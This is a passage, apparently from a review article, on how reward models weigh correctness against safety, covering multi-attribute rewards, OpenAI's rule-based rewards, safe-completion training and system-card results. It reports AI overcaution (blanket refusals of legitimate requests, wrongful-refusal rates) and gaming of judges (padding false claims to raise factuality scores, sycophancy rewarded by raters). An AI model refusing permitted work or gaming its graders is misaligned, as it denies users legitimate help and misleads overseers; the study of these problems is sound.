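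These experiments tested tone and relevance, not ethics. There is some evidence of a similar moral effect when people judge other people. The psychologists Stellar and Willer reported in 2018 that people judge someone who has behaved immorally to be less competent. If raters treat AI systems the same way, a deceitful answer would lose points for correctness as well as for honesty, and the two scores would partly count the same fault twice. The effect cannot be overwhelming in the chat data, since raters sometimes rank a dangerous answer as the more helpful one. Asking the two questions in separate tasks, as Anthropic and DeepMind did, should further reduce the risk of double counting.

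In HelpSteer2, ratings of correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94, up from 0.85 in an earlier dataset, so the two ratings carry nearly the same information. Wang and colleagues explain that almost all the newer answers were coherent, which left accuracy as the main thing that made one more helpful than another. That is plausible, but a halo effect, in which raters score both qualities from one general impression, would produce the same pattern, so the high correlation alone doesn't prove either explanation.

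Replacing human raters with a language model as judge does not obviously solve this problem. Sadhu and colleagues' automatic judge had an average kappa with their human raters of 0.74 for safety and 0.38 for helpfulness, slightly below the agreement between people. In *Clarify User Expertise* (2026), a judge model's agreement with people on accuracy, clarity and satisfaction averaged 0.79 by AC2, about as high as agreement between people. That comparison favours the judge, because it was compared with the combined score of several people, which is less noisy than one person's rating. A judge that closely matches human raters may also have learned to score confident-sounding answers too highly.

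### Agents that are harmless only because they fail

An agent can also score well on ethics because it is incompetent. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, tested eight AI agents that operate smartphones. They collected 700 moments at which the next action could cross a safety boundary. In one, the user wants to download a song and the screen shows a prompt for a paid subscription. A safe agent asks the user first, while an unsafe one taps the button to subscribe. An agent that taps somewhere irrelevant also spends no money, but it shows no judgement.

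Tang and colleagues therefore used three labels: safe, unsafe, and failure to do anything useful. Results for four of the agents on the 684 cases that a program could score show why.

| Agent | Safe | Unsafe | Nothing useful | Harmless in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 89.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 92.1% |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 15.9% | 34.8% | 49.3% | 65.2% |
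| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 90.5% |

With only two labels, AutoGLM looks slightly safer than Gemini, although it chose the safe action less than a third as often. Its apparent safety could disappear as it gets better at using a phone. When the researchers removed the screenshots in a smaller test, unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1% on average, while failures to do anything useful rose from 35.3% to 77.0%. If an ethics score counted only harm, the agents would have scored better without screenshots.

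Two experts applied the three labels fairly consistently. They agreed on 86.1% of 158 outputs (kappa 0.78) and on 85.0% of 40 borderline ones (kappa 0.75). The third label is imperfect because it covers any action that matches neither the expected safe response nor the expected unsafe one. For example, some agents sensibly asked the user for confirmation when the expected response was a particular tap. Counting all 98 such cases as safe raised no agent's safe rate by more than 4.8 percentage points and left the agents' ranking unchanged.

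### What to do with disagreement

Developers can discard what raters dispute. *TherapyGym* (2026), which trains and tests therapy chatbots, dropped two rating dimensions because correlation or agreement between raters was 0.35 or lower. The two were guided discovery, in which a therapist helps clients reach their own conclusions, and the use of techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. The remaining reward was easier to learn, but it gives a chatbot no direct credit for either skill. For an ethics score, discarding disputed answers would remove many of the hard cases where developers most need guidance.

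Majority vote keeps every item and gives each a single label, but it discards how close the vote was. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to all 100 verdicts gives A a lead of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. If the developer first replaces each verdict with the majority's choice, the data contain only wins for A. Fitting the formula then pushes A's lead up without limit, and the reward model learns to predict that raters always prefer A, even though 40 of them preferred B.

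Keeping the full distribution avoids this false certainty but requires many more ratings per answer. If 40% of people find an answer harmful, the developer still has to decide whether to allow it. A rule that blocks any answer flagged by at least a quarter of raters is itself a moral position. The distribution also doesn't show why raters disagree. A 60–40 split can come from a confusing instruction, which the developer should fix, or from a conflict of values, which better wording won't remove.

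Modelling groups separately can show how much they differ from one another. If 60% of people object overall, every group may be divided, or 90% of one half of the population and 30% of the other half may object. However, modelling groups separately requires personal information about raters, and the groups soon become small. Rastogi and colleagues had 630 people in 30 groups, only 21 in each. People within a group also disagree, so treating the group's average as its members' view repeats the fault of majority voting on a smaller scale.

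Mishra and colleagues recommend inspecting the items on which a group's ratings differ from the crowd's. If the group's ratings reflect a distinct view of harm, the developer can include them, suitably weighted, when training the reward model. Measures of agreement cannot determine that weight. Weighting each group equally, weighting groups by population, and giving extra weight to the people an image depicts would produce three different models from the same ratings.

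## Feedback by type of error and by attribute

Raters who disagree about which of two answers is better may still agree that a particular sentence is false. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked people to mark errors where they occurred and trained a separate reward model for each type of error. Other researchers scored whole answers on many attributes, such as correctness, detail and honesty. Both methods give developers more separate scores to train on than the early chat assistants had, but few of the added scores concern ethics.

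### A reward for each sentence

In Wu and colleagues' main experiment, a small language model (T5-large) answered ambiguous factual questions using passages that contained the information. Raters looked for three types of error. Each type had its own reward model, which scored text in units suited to that type of error.

| Type of error | Unit scored | Weight in training | Reward model's accuracy |
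|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Part of a sentence | 0.3 | 69.6% |
| False or unsupported statements | Sentence | 0.5 | 77.8% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 0.3 | 70.9% of pairs |

A reward model trained on the same raters' overall preferences ranked only 57.2% of pairs correctly, which suggests that a narrow question is easier to learn.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The reward for token t is

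r(t) = Σₖ Σⱼ 1[t = Tₖⱼ] × wₖ × Rₖ(x, y, j) − β × log[P(t) / P₀(t)],

where x is the question, y is the answer and Rₖ(x, y, j) is the score for error type k on segment j. Tₖⱼ is the position of that segment's last token, and 1[…] equals 1 at that position and 0 everywhere else. The final term discourages drift from the starting model: P and P₀ are the probabilities that the policy and the starting model give the token, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

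Wu and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The first sentence of the answer wrongly states that it takes longer, and the second correctly explains that water boils at a lower temperature there. Each sentence receives 0.3 for relevance. The false one loses 0.5, the true one gains 0.5, and completeness adds 0.3 at the end. The total is 0.9, even though the answer is wrong. A true first sentence would raise the total to 1.9, so training still favours the correct answer. The penalty is applied at the false sentence, whereas an overall preference score would be applied only at the last token.

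The error types are not fully independent. Raters did not check text for falsehoods once they had marked it as irrelevant. This avoided penalising the same words twice, but the factuality model therefore learned little about false statements that were also irrelevant.

### What the experiments found

Wu and colleagues compared their method with ordinary RLHF based on the same raters' overall preferences. Both kinds of feedback took about six minutes per question. On 200 test questions, people found the new method's answers more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. They also found fewer factual errors in them. For overall quality, they preferred the new method in 61 cases (30.5%) and ordinary RLHF in 49 (24.5%), a gap that could easily be due to chance.

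The factuality reward model gave similar results. It classified 74.9% of the starting model's sentences as free of factual errors, compared with 78.1% after ordinary RLHF and 81.6% after the new method. This comparison is biased toward the new method, because its policy was trained against the same reward model.

Another experiment trained GPT-2 to be less toxic, using scores from Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector, as the reward. In one version, the model received a score for the whole text at the end, while in the other it received a score after each sentence for how much that sentence had changed the text's toxicity.

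| Model | Toxicity (0 to 1) | Perplexity (lower is more fluent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| One score for the whole text | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| A score after each sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

The sentence scores add up to the score for the whole text, apart from a constant, so both versions reward the same thing overall. The improvement therefore seems to come from rewarding each sentence separately. This supports local feedback but not separating feedback by type of error, since toxicity was the only score. The question-answering experiment had three types of error, but none was ethical. Neither experiment trained a model on a correctness score and an ethics score together.

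### Changing the weights

To see whether a developer could adjust the model's behaviour, Wu and colleagues trained it three times with different weights on relevance and kept the other weights fixed. The reward models gave these results:

| Weight on relevance | Relevant parts | Factual sentences | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 99 |
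| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 | 110 |

When Wu and colleagues gave relevance less weight, the model copied more background from the passages, and its answers became longer, more complete and apparently more factual. When they removed the relevance score entirely, the average answer length rose to 179 and the model copied large amounts of text.

Factuality rose partly because it was measured as the share of sentences that are factual, which increases when an answer includes more true background information. More than 80% of the factual errors were in direct answers to the question, not in background information. If an answer has one false direct statement and one true background sentence, half its sentences are factual. Copying two more true sentences raises the share to 75% without correcting the error. An ethics score averaged over sentences would have the same flaw, because harmless text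 could raise the score of an answer that contains a dangerous instruction.

### Scoring whole answers on many attributes

Wang and colleagues trained reward models to predict HelpSteer2's five ratings (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) on a scale from 0 to 4. Unlike Bradley–Terry scores, these are comparable across prompts. For training a policy, they combined three of the predictions:

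score = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence.

None of the five attributes measures ethics, and raters merely flagged unsafe content. A reward model built on Llama 3 70B and trained on these attributes was still right on 92.8% of the safety items in RewardBench, a test of reward models. The same base model trained on HH-RLHF, which includes harmlessness comparisons, was right on 81.2%. Wang and colleagues suggest that helpful answers also tend to be safe. A good safety result therefore doesn't prove that a reward model scores ethics separately.

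Fixed weights suit some prompts badly, since safety matters more for a question about explosives than for one about algebra. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built a reward model called ArmoRM that sets the weights separately for each prompt. It predicts 19 attributes, and a small gating network reads the prompt and assigns each attribute a weight:

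R = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) × (rᵢ − λᵢ × v),

where rᵢ is the score for attribute i, gᵢ(x) is its weight for prompt x, and v is the verbosity score. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Most attribute scores rose with verbosity, so the researchers chose each λᵢ to remove that correlation on a reference dataset.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for an ordinary reward model of the same size, and its safety score rose from 87.8 to 92.2. It nearly matched a HelpSteer2 model more than 40 times its size, which scored 89.3. But ArmoRM's gating network was trained on ten additional preference datasets, so the gain may come partly from extra data. The network also sets the weights from the prompt alone. If it gives safety a weight of 0.02 on an algebra question, an answer whose safety score falls from 1 to 0 loses only 0.02 points before the verbosity correction. By contrast, Llama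 2's rule switched to the safety score on untagged prompts when that score fell below 0.15.

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, got attribute scores without training a model to predict them. They asked an existing language model to rate each answer from 1 to 10 on 13 features, with a separate prompt for each feature. They then fitted one weight per feature to people's choices:

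P(A over B) = σ(Σᵢ wᵢ × [rᵢ(A) − rᵢ(B)]).

Williams (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback*, trained a separate preference model for each of 13 principles, a method called MORLAIF. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of answers on one principle at a time, with instructions to ignore their other qualities. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting version of Llama 2 7B by a large margin to one trained with a single preference model. In comparisons judged by GPT-4 Turbo, the advantage shrank as model size increased, so it may be small for much larger models.

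These methods cover correctness and ethics very unevenly:

| Method | Correctness | Ethics | Other attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues' question answering | False or unsupported statements | None | 2 |
| HelpSteer2 | Correctness | None | 4 |
| ArmoRM | Correctness, truthfulness | Safety, honesty | 15 |
| Compositional preference models | Factuality | Bias | 11 |
| MORLAIF | Factuality | Ethicality, toxicity, sycophancy, bias | 8 |

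Most of the other attributes concern style, relevance or general helpfulness. Only MORLAIF has more ethical attributes than correctness ones. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is partly a matter of correctness and partly one of ethics because it can make an answer false as well as dishonest.

*Pragma-VL* (2026) tests the separation of safety and helpfulness more directly, in a model that handles both images and text. A policy trained with a single-output reward model learned to give stock refusals to harmful and legitimate requests alike, and its scores fell far below their starting point. Training with a reward model that first learned separate attribute scores and then learned to combine them brought only marginal gains. The paper's own design, which also has several outputs, did better. Separate outputs therefore seem to help prevent blanket refusals, but the result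 depends heavily on how the reward model learns to combine them.

### Do attribute scores measure what their names suggest?

HelpSteer2's ratings of correctness and helpfulness are so closely correlated that it hardly matters how a developer divides weight between them. If the developer swapped the two weights in the formula above, ignoring coherence, the correlation between the old and new scores would be above 0.99.

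Go and colleagues' features are also mostly positively correlated. To measure the benefit of separating them, the researchers had each preference model pick the best of 16 answers and had Claude 2 compare that answer with a randomly chosen one.

| Preference model, all built on Flan-T5-XL | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Standard | 58.8% |
| Helpfulness alone | 70.7% |
| Six features | 75.4% |
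| All features | 74.2% |

About three-quarters of the gain came from asking a language model one broad question about helpfulness. The rest is about as large as the statistical error, so it is weak evidence for separate scoring. The fitted weights are also hard to interpret. The weight on relevance was slightly negative, probably because relevance overlaps with other features, since people are unlikely to dislike relevant answers.

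Two false answers about who painted the Mona Lisa show how one attribute can affect the score for another. GPT-3.5 scored both answers on a scale where 0 is the average. The first named Gian Lorenzo Bernini in a single short sentence and got −0.85 for factuality. The second named a "Gian Lorenzo da Sica" and added several sentences of padding. It got 1.90 for detail and an above-average 0.28 for factuality. This is the pattern one would expect if the factuality score partly measured detail, but one pair proves little in general, and a stronger judge would probably catch the error.

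High correlations alone don't prove that scores are mislabelled, and narrower questions can still produce distinct scores. Wu and colleagues' relevance and completeness scores moved in opposite directions early in training, which would be unlikely if both measured general quality. In MORLAIF, sycophancy correlated only weakly with the other principles.

Sycophancy was also the only principle to receive a negative weight when Williams fitted the weights to human preferences, because the answers people chose were more sycophantic than those they rejected. A single preference model would have learned this preference without making it visible. With separate models, a developer can set the weight to zero or reverse it. Williams reports that doing so slightly lowers agreement with the human data, as one would expect when correcting a fault in the data.

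Williams also compared methods of combining the principles, including a weighted sum, the lowest score, the median and a geometric mean. All performed about equally well. The choice could still matter for ethics, because the methods differ most when an answer does very well on one principle and very badly on another. If such cases are rare, they have little effect on an average win rate.

### Are separate scores harder to exploit?

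Go and colleagues tested over-optimisation with a gold model, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton had. They selected the best answer from increasingly large groups and checked whether the trained model's score still rose with the gold score. On HH-RLHF, the rank correlation between these scores was 0.93 for the Flan-T5 compositional model and 0.67 for the standard one. On a dataset of forum replies, the correlations were 0.93 and 0.06 respectively.

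The researchers' summary for a general audience, also titled *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, argues that a model with only 13 adjustable numbers has little room to learn accidental patterns. That is persuasive for the step that combines the scores, but the scores still come from a language model, which a policy can learn to fool, for instance by adding detail to false claims. The summary also acknowledges that the weights depend on human choices, which sometimes favour authoritative answers over factual ones.

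Giving correctness a large weight doesn't guarantee more correct answers. When Wang and colleagues trained a policy on the weighted HelpSteer2 score, its result on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of correctness, fell from 0.603 to 0.563. They suspect the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions. Training with a different algorithm on helpfulness rankings alone raised the result to 0.632.

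### When the right weights change after training

A developer may need to change how much weight each score gets, for example when a company tightens its safety policy or one customer wants more caution than another. Even if the developer has kept the scores separate, they may have to retrain the model under the new weights, as Wu and colleagues did. SteerLM, which Wang and colleagues applied to HelpSteer2, avoids this by training the model to write answers with requested attribute values. Wang and colleagues tested only one main set of values, so their results don't show how well the model adapts to others. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) reuses the HelpSteer2 ratings to test steering toward different targets.

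*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) makes a theoretical case for separation. Gans first considers a scorer that the developer can train to estimate accurately the probability that an answer is acceptable, leaving the choice of cutoff for later. If the loss from showing a bad answer is a and the loss from withholding a good one is b, the best cutoff is a / (a + b). With losses of 9 and 1, the system should show an answer only if it is at least 90% likely to be acceptable. If the first loss falls to 3, the developer can lower the cutoff to 75% without retraining the scorer.

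Alternatively, the developer can build the costs into training by penalising some errors more than others. With unlimited data and computing power, both methods would lead to the same decisions. Because these are limited, Gans argues, built-in costs can reduce the benefit of learning to distinguish between cases. Suppose half of all answers are 95% likely to be acceptable and the other half 75%. With an accurate scorer and a cutoff of 90%, the system shows the first half. A less discriminating scorer might sort the answers into groups in which 88% and 82% of answers are acceptable. The system then shows nothing, which raises its average cost from 0.60 to 0.85, and changing the cutoff later cannot recover the lost distinction.

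Gans proves that the accurate scorer is at least as good for every such decision, under several assumptions:

- The outcome is yes or no.
- Training behaves like a choice of how much to learn, given the cost of learning.
- Building in preferences lowers the value of learning more.
- One of the two scorers is at least as informative as the other in every respect.

The third assumption can fail. With some common ways of weighting errors, built-in preferences could make the scorer more informative. The result can also reverse if people find probabilities too hard to use, although Gans notes that a simpler display might solve that problem without retraining the scorer.

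Gans uses a different argument for RLHF. Suppose answer A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness, and B scores 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, A scores higher overall, at 0.78 to 0.69. If the weights later swap, B scores higher, at 0.81 to 0.62. A policy trained hard on the original weights will still give A almost every time, while a system that keeps both answers available and chooses once it knows the weights will give B. Gans proves that the second system does better on average whenever the weights may change in a way that makes a different answer best, provided that RLHF has pushed the policy strongly enough toward the answer that was best under the original weights.

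This proof compares a fixed policy with an ideal selector that has accurate scores for each quality and unlimited compute to search every possible answer. It does not compare one reward model with several, and the paper has no experiments. A real system can consider only a few answers, and the best one may not be among them. Gans accepts that RLHF can be better when searching takes a lot of compute, and proves that RLHF improves results when the goal is stable and the reward is accurate. The case for separate scores is therefore strongest when weights are likely to change and the system has enough compute to compare many answers.

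*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) considers learning a safety score from many users' choices and adding it to the reward for a new task. If all users prefer safe behaviour, the score will favour it too. But the score can also reflect individual users' tastes that conflict with the new task, and its weight needs careful tuning, especially when the score and the task reward have very different numerical scales.

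## OpenAI's rule-based rewards and safe-completion training

OpenAI has used two methods to weigh safety against helpfulness. Since the launch of GPT-4, it has used rule-based rewards, which fit the weights to examples, according to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*. For GPT-5, in 2025, it introduced safe-completion training, which needs no weights because it multiplies the safety and helpfulness scores.

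### Turning a policy into yes-or-no statements

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wanted to rely less on human raters. Ratings go out of date when a safety policy changes, and raters fill gaps in their instructions with their own views. In one experiment, some raters preferred answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped people outside the US.

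The method starts from a written policy that assigns one of three responses to each type of request. A hard refusal, used for requests such as criminal advice, is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal, used for requests about self-harm, also acknowledges the person's feelings. The model should comply with all other requests, including harmless ones that sound dangerous.

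Mu and colleagues wrote 21 propositions, which are true-or-false statements about an answer, such as that it contains a short apology. A judge model estimates the probability that each proposition is true. They found that language models judge individual propositions more accurately than they rate an answer against a whole policy. The method uses these estimates to compute the probability that the answer belongs to each of five classes, which range from ideal to disallowed. Mu and colleagues labelled only 518 answers, which they used to refine the judge's instructions, whereas Sparrow's rule model needed more than 14,000 rated conversations.

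One of OpenAI's prompts asks how to create a bomb. The table compares a brief refusal from OpenAI's trained model, a moralising refusal from a model trained only to be helpful, and an invented answer that gives instructions. The safety scores come from a simplified version of the method in which the researchers set the value of each class by hand.

| | Brief refusal | Moralising refusal | Instructions |
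|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an apology | Yes | Yes | No |
| States that it can't help | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judges the user | No | Yes | No |
| Contains disallowed content | No | No | Yes |
| Class | Ideal | Unacceptable | Disallowed |
| Safety score | 1 | −1/3 | −1 |

In practice the judge returns probabilities. If it assigns the brief refusal a 90% probability of being ideal and a 10% probability of being unacceptable, the score is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1/3, or 0.87.

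The full method adds a weighted sum of these probabilities to the score from an ordinary reward model that learned only from helpfulness comparisons:

R = R_helpful + Σᵢ wᵢ × φᵢ,

where φᵢ is the probability of a proposition or class and wᵢ is its weight.

The weights have to suit the scale of the helpfulness score. If the three answers score 0.5, 0.8 and 3 for helpfulness, adding the safety scores from the table gives 1.5, 0.47 and 2, so the bomb instructions rank first. Multiplying the safety scores by 5 first gives 5.5, −0.87 and −2, which puts the answers in the right order.

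To find suitable weights, Mu and colleagues had a model write four answers of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. They then minimised the average of

max(0, 1 + R(worse answer) − R(better answer))

over pairs of answers to the same prompt. This loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least one point. For the three answers above, it falls from 1.34 to zero when the multiplier rises from 1 to 5. The real method fits a separate weight for each of about 20 probabilities, which takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

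### Fewer wrongful refusals than human feedback, but more unsafe answers

Mu and colleagues compared their model with one trained only for helpfulness and one that also learned from human safety ratings. Members of the team judged answers to 353 prompts without knowing which model wrote each answer. The last column of the table gives ratings from Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations.

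| Training | No disallowed content | Harmless requests answered | Safe on real unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 85.7% |
| Human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 98.8% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 95.2% |

The paper combines the first two columns into an F1 score, which is high only if both are high. The model trained with rule-based rewards scored 97.1, and the one trained on human ratings scored 91.7. But F1 counts a wrongful refusal as just as bad as a disallowed answer, which few people would accept when the disallowed answer gives bomb instructions. On the real unsafe prompts, the rule-based model gave about four times as many unsafe answers as the other.

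A test on a smaller model gives better evidence that the method improved the trade-off between avoiding disallowed content and answering harmless requests. With the hand-set scores multiplied by ten, 98.6% of the model's answers contained no disallowed content, close to the 99.3% achieved with human ratings. The model also answered 87.7% of harmless requests, compared with 75.3% with human ratings.

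The human-feedback baseline may have been weaker than necessary. Its first version refused every harmless request in the test, because only a third of the rated examples for such requests included a bad refusal. The researchers added refusals by hand and retrained it. Some of the remaining caution could still come from the choice of examples rather than from human feedback in general. Rule-based rewards avoid this problem by penalising wrongful refusals whenever the model produces them during training.

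Rule-based rewards need a capable judge. The largest judge assessed 94% of propositions correctly on average, while the three smaller ones ranged from 44% to 75%. Safety stayed about constant across judge sizes, but weaker judges led to more wrongful refusals.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

Rule-based rewards still require a decision about whether to refuse a request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) argues that this works badly for dual-use requests, which can serve legitimate or harmful ends. Its example is a request for the electrical specifications needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model, which had learned to refuse unsafe requests, gave full specifications when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused to give the same information when the wording was more suspicious.

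Safe-completion training scores the answer. One judge gives it a safety score s between 0 and 1, where 1 means full compliance with OpenAI's policy and 0 means a severe or definite violation. Another gives it a helpfulness score h, also between 0 and 1. The reward is

r = h × s.

Before this stage, the model learns from examples to consult the policy and choose among a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives.

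OpenAI also changed its policy on wrongdoing, which had required the model to refuse requests for "advice or instructions". The new test is whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier, so the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work but not a usable procedure. Explicit intent still counts, so someone who announces a plan to blow up a building should get a refusal even if the information would otherwise be acceptable.

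### What counts as help when the model declines

An answer can score for helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by helping indirectly, such as by offering safe alternatives or clearly explaining why the model won't comply. In the pyrotechnics example, GPT-5 declined to give figures. It referred the user to fire-safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to write a checklist for suppliers and a circuit template without numbers.

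Multiplication makes this indirect credit necessary, because a refusal would otherwise earn no more than a dangerous answer.

OpenAI's idea of a good refusal had changed considerably. Under rule-based rewards, an ideal hard refusal could contain only an apology and a statement that the model can't help, and references to laws or policies counted against it. Under those rules, GPT-5's reply to the pyrotechnics request would have scored lower than a one-line apology. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a method that steers a model while it is in use, falls between the two approaches because it keeps the refusal boundary but makes the response more constructive.

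The credit for indirect help also mixes task correctness with ethical quality. The helpfulness judge rewards well-reasoned refusals and support for the user's well-being, which are partly ethical qualities. It returns a single number, so a score of 0.7 can mean that the model completed most of the task or that it declined gracefully.

### Addition and multiplication on the same request

The table gives invented scores for four possible replies to the pyrotechnics request.

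| Answer | h | s | h + 0.5 × s | h + s | h × s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full specifications | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Overview with a few key figures | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.54 |
| Standards, checklist and template | 0.6 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| One-line refusal | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

When the scores are added with a weight of 0.5 on safety, the overview, which partly violates the policy, ranks highest, and the full specifications rank far above a refusal. The checklist ranks highest when the scores are added with equal weights or multiplied.

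Multiplication is less strict than it looks. It removes all credit only when s is zero, and a partial violation keeps part of its reward. If the judge gave the overview 0.7 for safety, its product would be 0.63 and it would beat the checklist, while the equal sum would produce a tie. More generally, a fully compliant answer with helpfulness g beats a partial violation under the equal sum if g is greater than h + s − 1, but under the product only if g is greater than h × s. The product never sets the lower bar, because

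h × s − (h + s − 1) = (1 − h) × (1 − s),

which cannot be negative. Yuan and colleagues describe their aim as maximising helpfulness while "strictly adhering" to the policy. The formula achieves this only if the judge gives even small violations very low scores.

The equal sum does well here because both scores stay between 0 and 1. The helpfulness score in rule-based rewards has no such limit, so a harmful answer can score high enough on helpfulness to outweigh any fixed penalty. Multiplying that answer's helpfulness score by zero prevents this.

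One objection to multiplication is that it makes the safety judge's errors more damaging. A false alarm that sets s to zero removes all credit for a good answer. The reward changes no more than it would under an equal sum, since an error of size e changes the product by h × e and the sum by e, but such errors can leave the model with less to learn from. If the judge wrongly gives zero to every answer on a harmless medical topic, all of them receive the same reward, and training cannot distinguish a good explanation from a useless one. A sum would still rank them by helpfulness.

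A missed violation is a problem under either rule, since the most detailed dangerous answer may then score highest.

### Effects on safety, severity and helpfulness

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe-completion training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, but those models differ in many other ways. Neither comparison isolates the effect of multiplication, because even the controlled one changed the whole method of safety training.

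Outside reviewers compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, with three to five people judging each pair. They did not see OpenAI's policy.

| Model | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled test, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled test, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

In the controlled test, the share of answers that reviewers considered clearly unsafe was a third lower with safe-completion training. GPT-5 Thinking's share was half of o3's.

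A language model also graded answers to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones. In the controlled test, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left overall safety on malicious prompts about the same. Safety fell slightly on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, a category that made up two-thirds of all the prompts. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably less serious.

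The grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers to biology prompts as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. This lower severity is broadly consistent with GPT-5 Thinking having learned to leave out operational detail.

The largest gain in the automatic helpfulness ratings, more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4, came on malicious prompts in the controlled test. This gain is less impressive than its size suggests because the scale gives a bare refusal 1, safety advice 2 and useful alternatives 3, so replacing one-line refusals with explained ones raises the score almost by definition. The ratings also cover only safe answers, which leaves out the refusal-trained model's most detailed replies whenever they broke the policy. The human comparisons did not exclude unsafe answers, so they are stronger evidence that people found the new answers more helpful.

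### The developer writes the rules

Both methods measure compliance with OpenAI's policy, which is not the same as moral acceptability. A manipulative answer that no rule covers can get a perfect safety score, and a policy change can turn a violation into an ideal answer. Mu and colleagues assume that "relevant stakeholders" have already agreed on a policy, and leave how to write a good one outside the scope of their paper.

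Human feedback has the same problem, since the developer also writes the raters' instructions. With written propositions, a critic can at least point to a particular rule, such as the ban on adding anything to a hard refusal, and a developer can change it without collecting thousands of new ratings. Mu and colleagues published their propositions and code, which makes the rules easier to dispute, but users still have no say in them. OpenAI also acknowledges that moving safety checks from people to AI models can reduce human oversight and amplify the models' biases.

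The reviewers in Yuan and colleagues' study provide a partial check, because they applied their own ideas of safety and still preferred the new method. But they judged only the risk of enabling harm, so their ratings provide little evidence about honesty or fairness.

### System cards since GPT-5 and outside tests

OpenAI publishes a system card, or safety report, with each major model. The *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) describes GPT-5.2's safety measures as largely the same as GPT-5's, and the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a similar approach.

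The results for biology in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) show that the trade-off between safety and wrongful refusals has not gone away.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, severe-risk prompts | 90.0% | 96.1% | 95.8% | 94.3% |
| Safe answers, dual-use prompts | 92.1% | 95.5% | 92.6% | 91.1% |
| Harmless prompts not refused | 84.8% | 69.6% | 91.7% | 98.9% |

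Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of harmless prompts that the model did not refuse rose by 29 percentage points, while safety on dual-use prompts fell by 4.4 points. An average of the three rows would have shown only an improvement. A separate OpenAI system blocks some dual-use help that the model's training would allow, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus. Vetted organisations can apply for wider access.

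Three OpenAI documents from 2026, *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, each have a section called "Safe Completions". The main measure for Astra is the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's response and actions break no policy. A one-line refusal would count as a success, so the rate does not measure helpfulness. OpenAI tests for wrongful refusals separately and reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 on both measures. For agents, the tests cover the actions taken as well as the final response.

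Astra's training also brings back some consideration of who is asking. For users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk, the model can apply a stricter refusal boundary that covers more dual-use requests.

OpenAI ran most of these evaluations itself, and its figures are hard to compare over time. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 a safety score of 0.979 on prompts about violent illicit behaviour, but the GPT-5.6 card gives the same model 0.940. OpenAI explains that it retests the latest versions of older models and that its policies, graders and datasets change. The GPT-5.5 card also attributes a low score on hate speech to translation requests that did not violate the policy.

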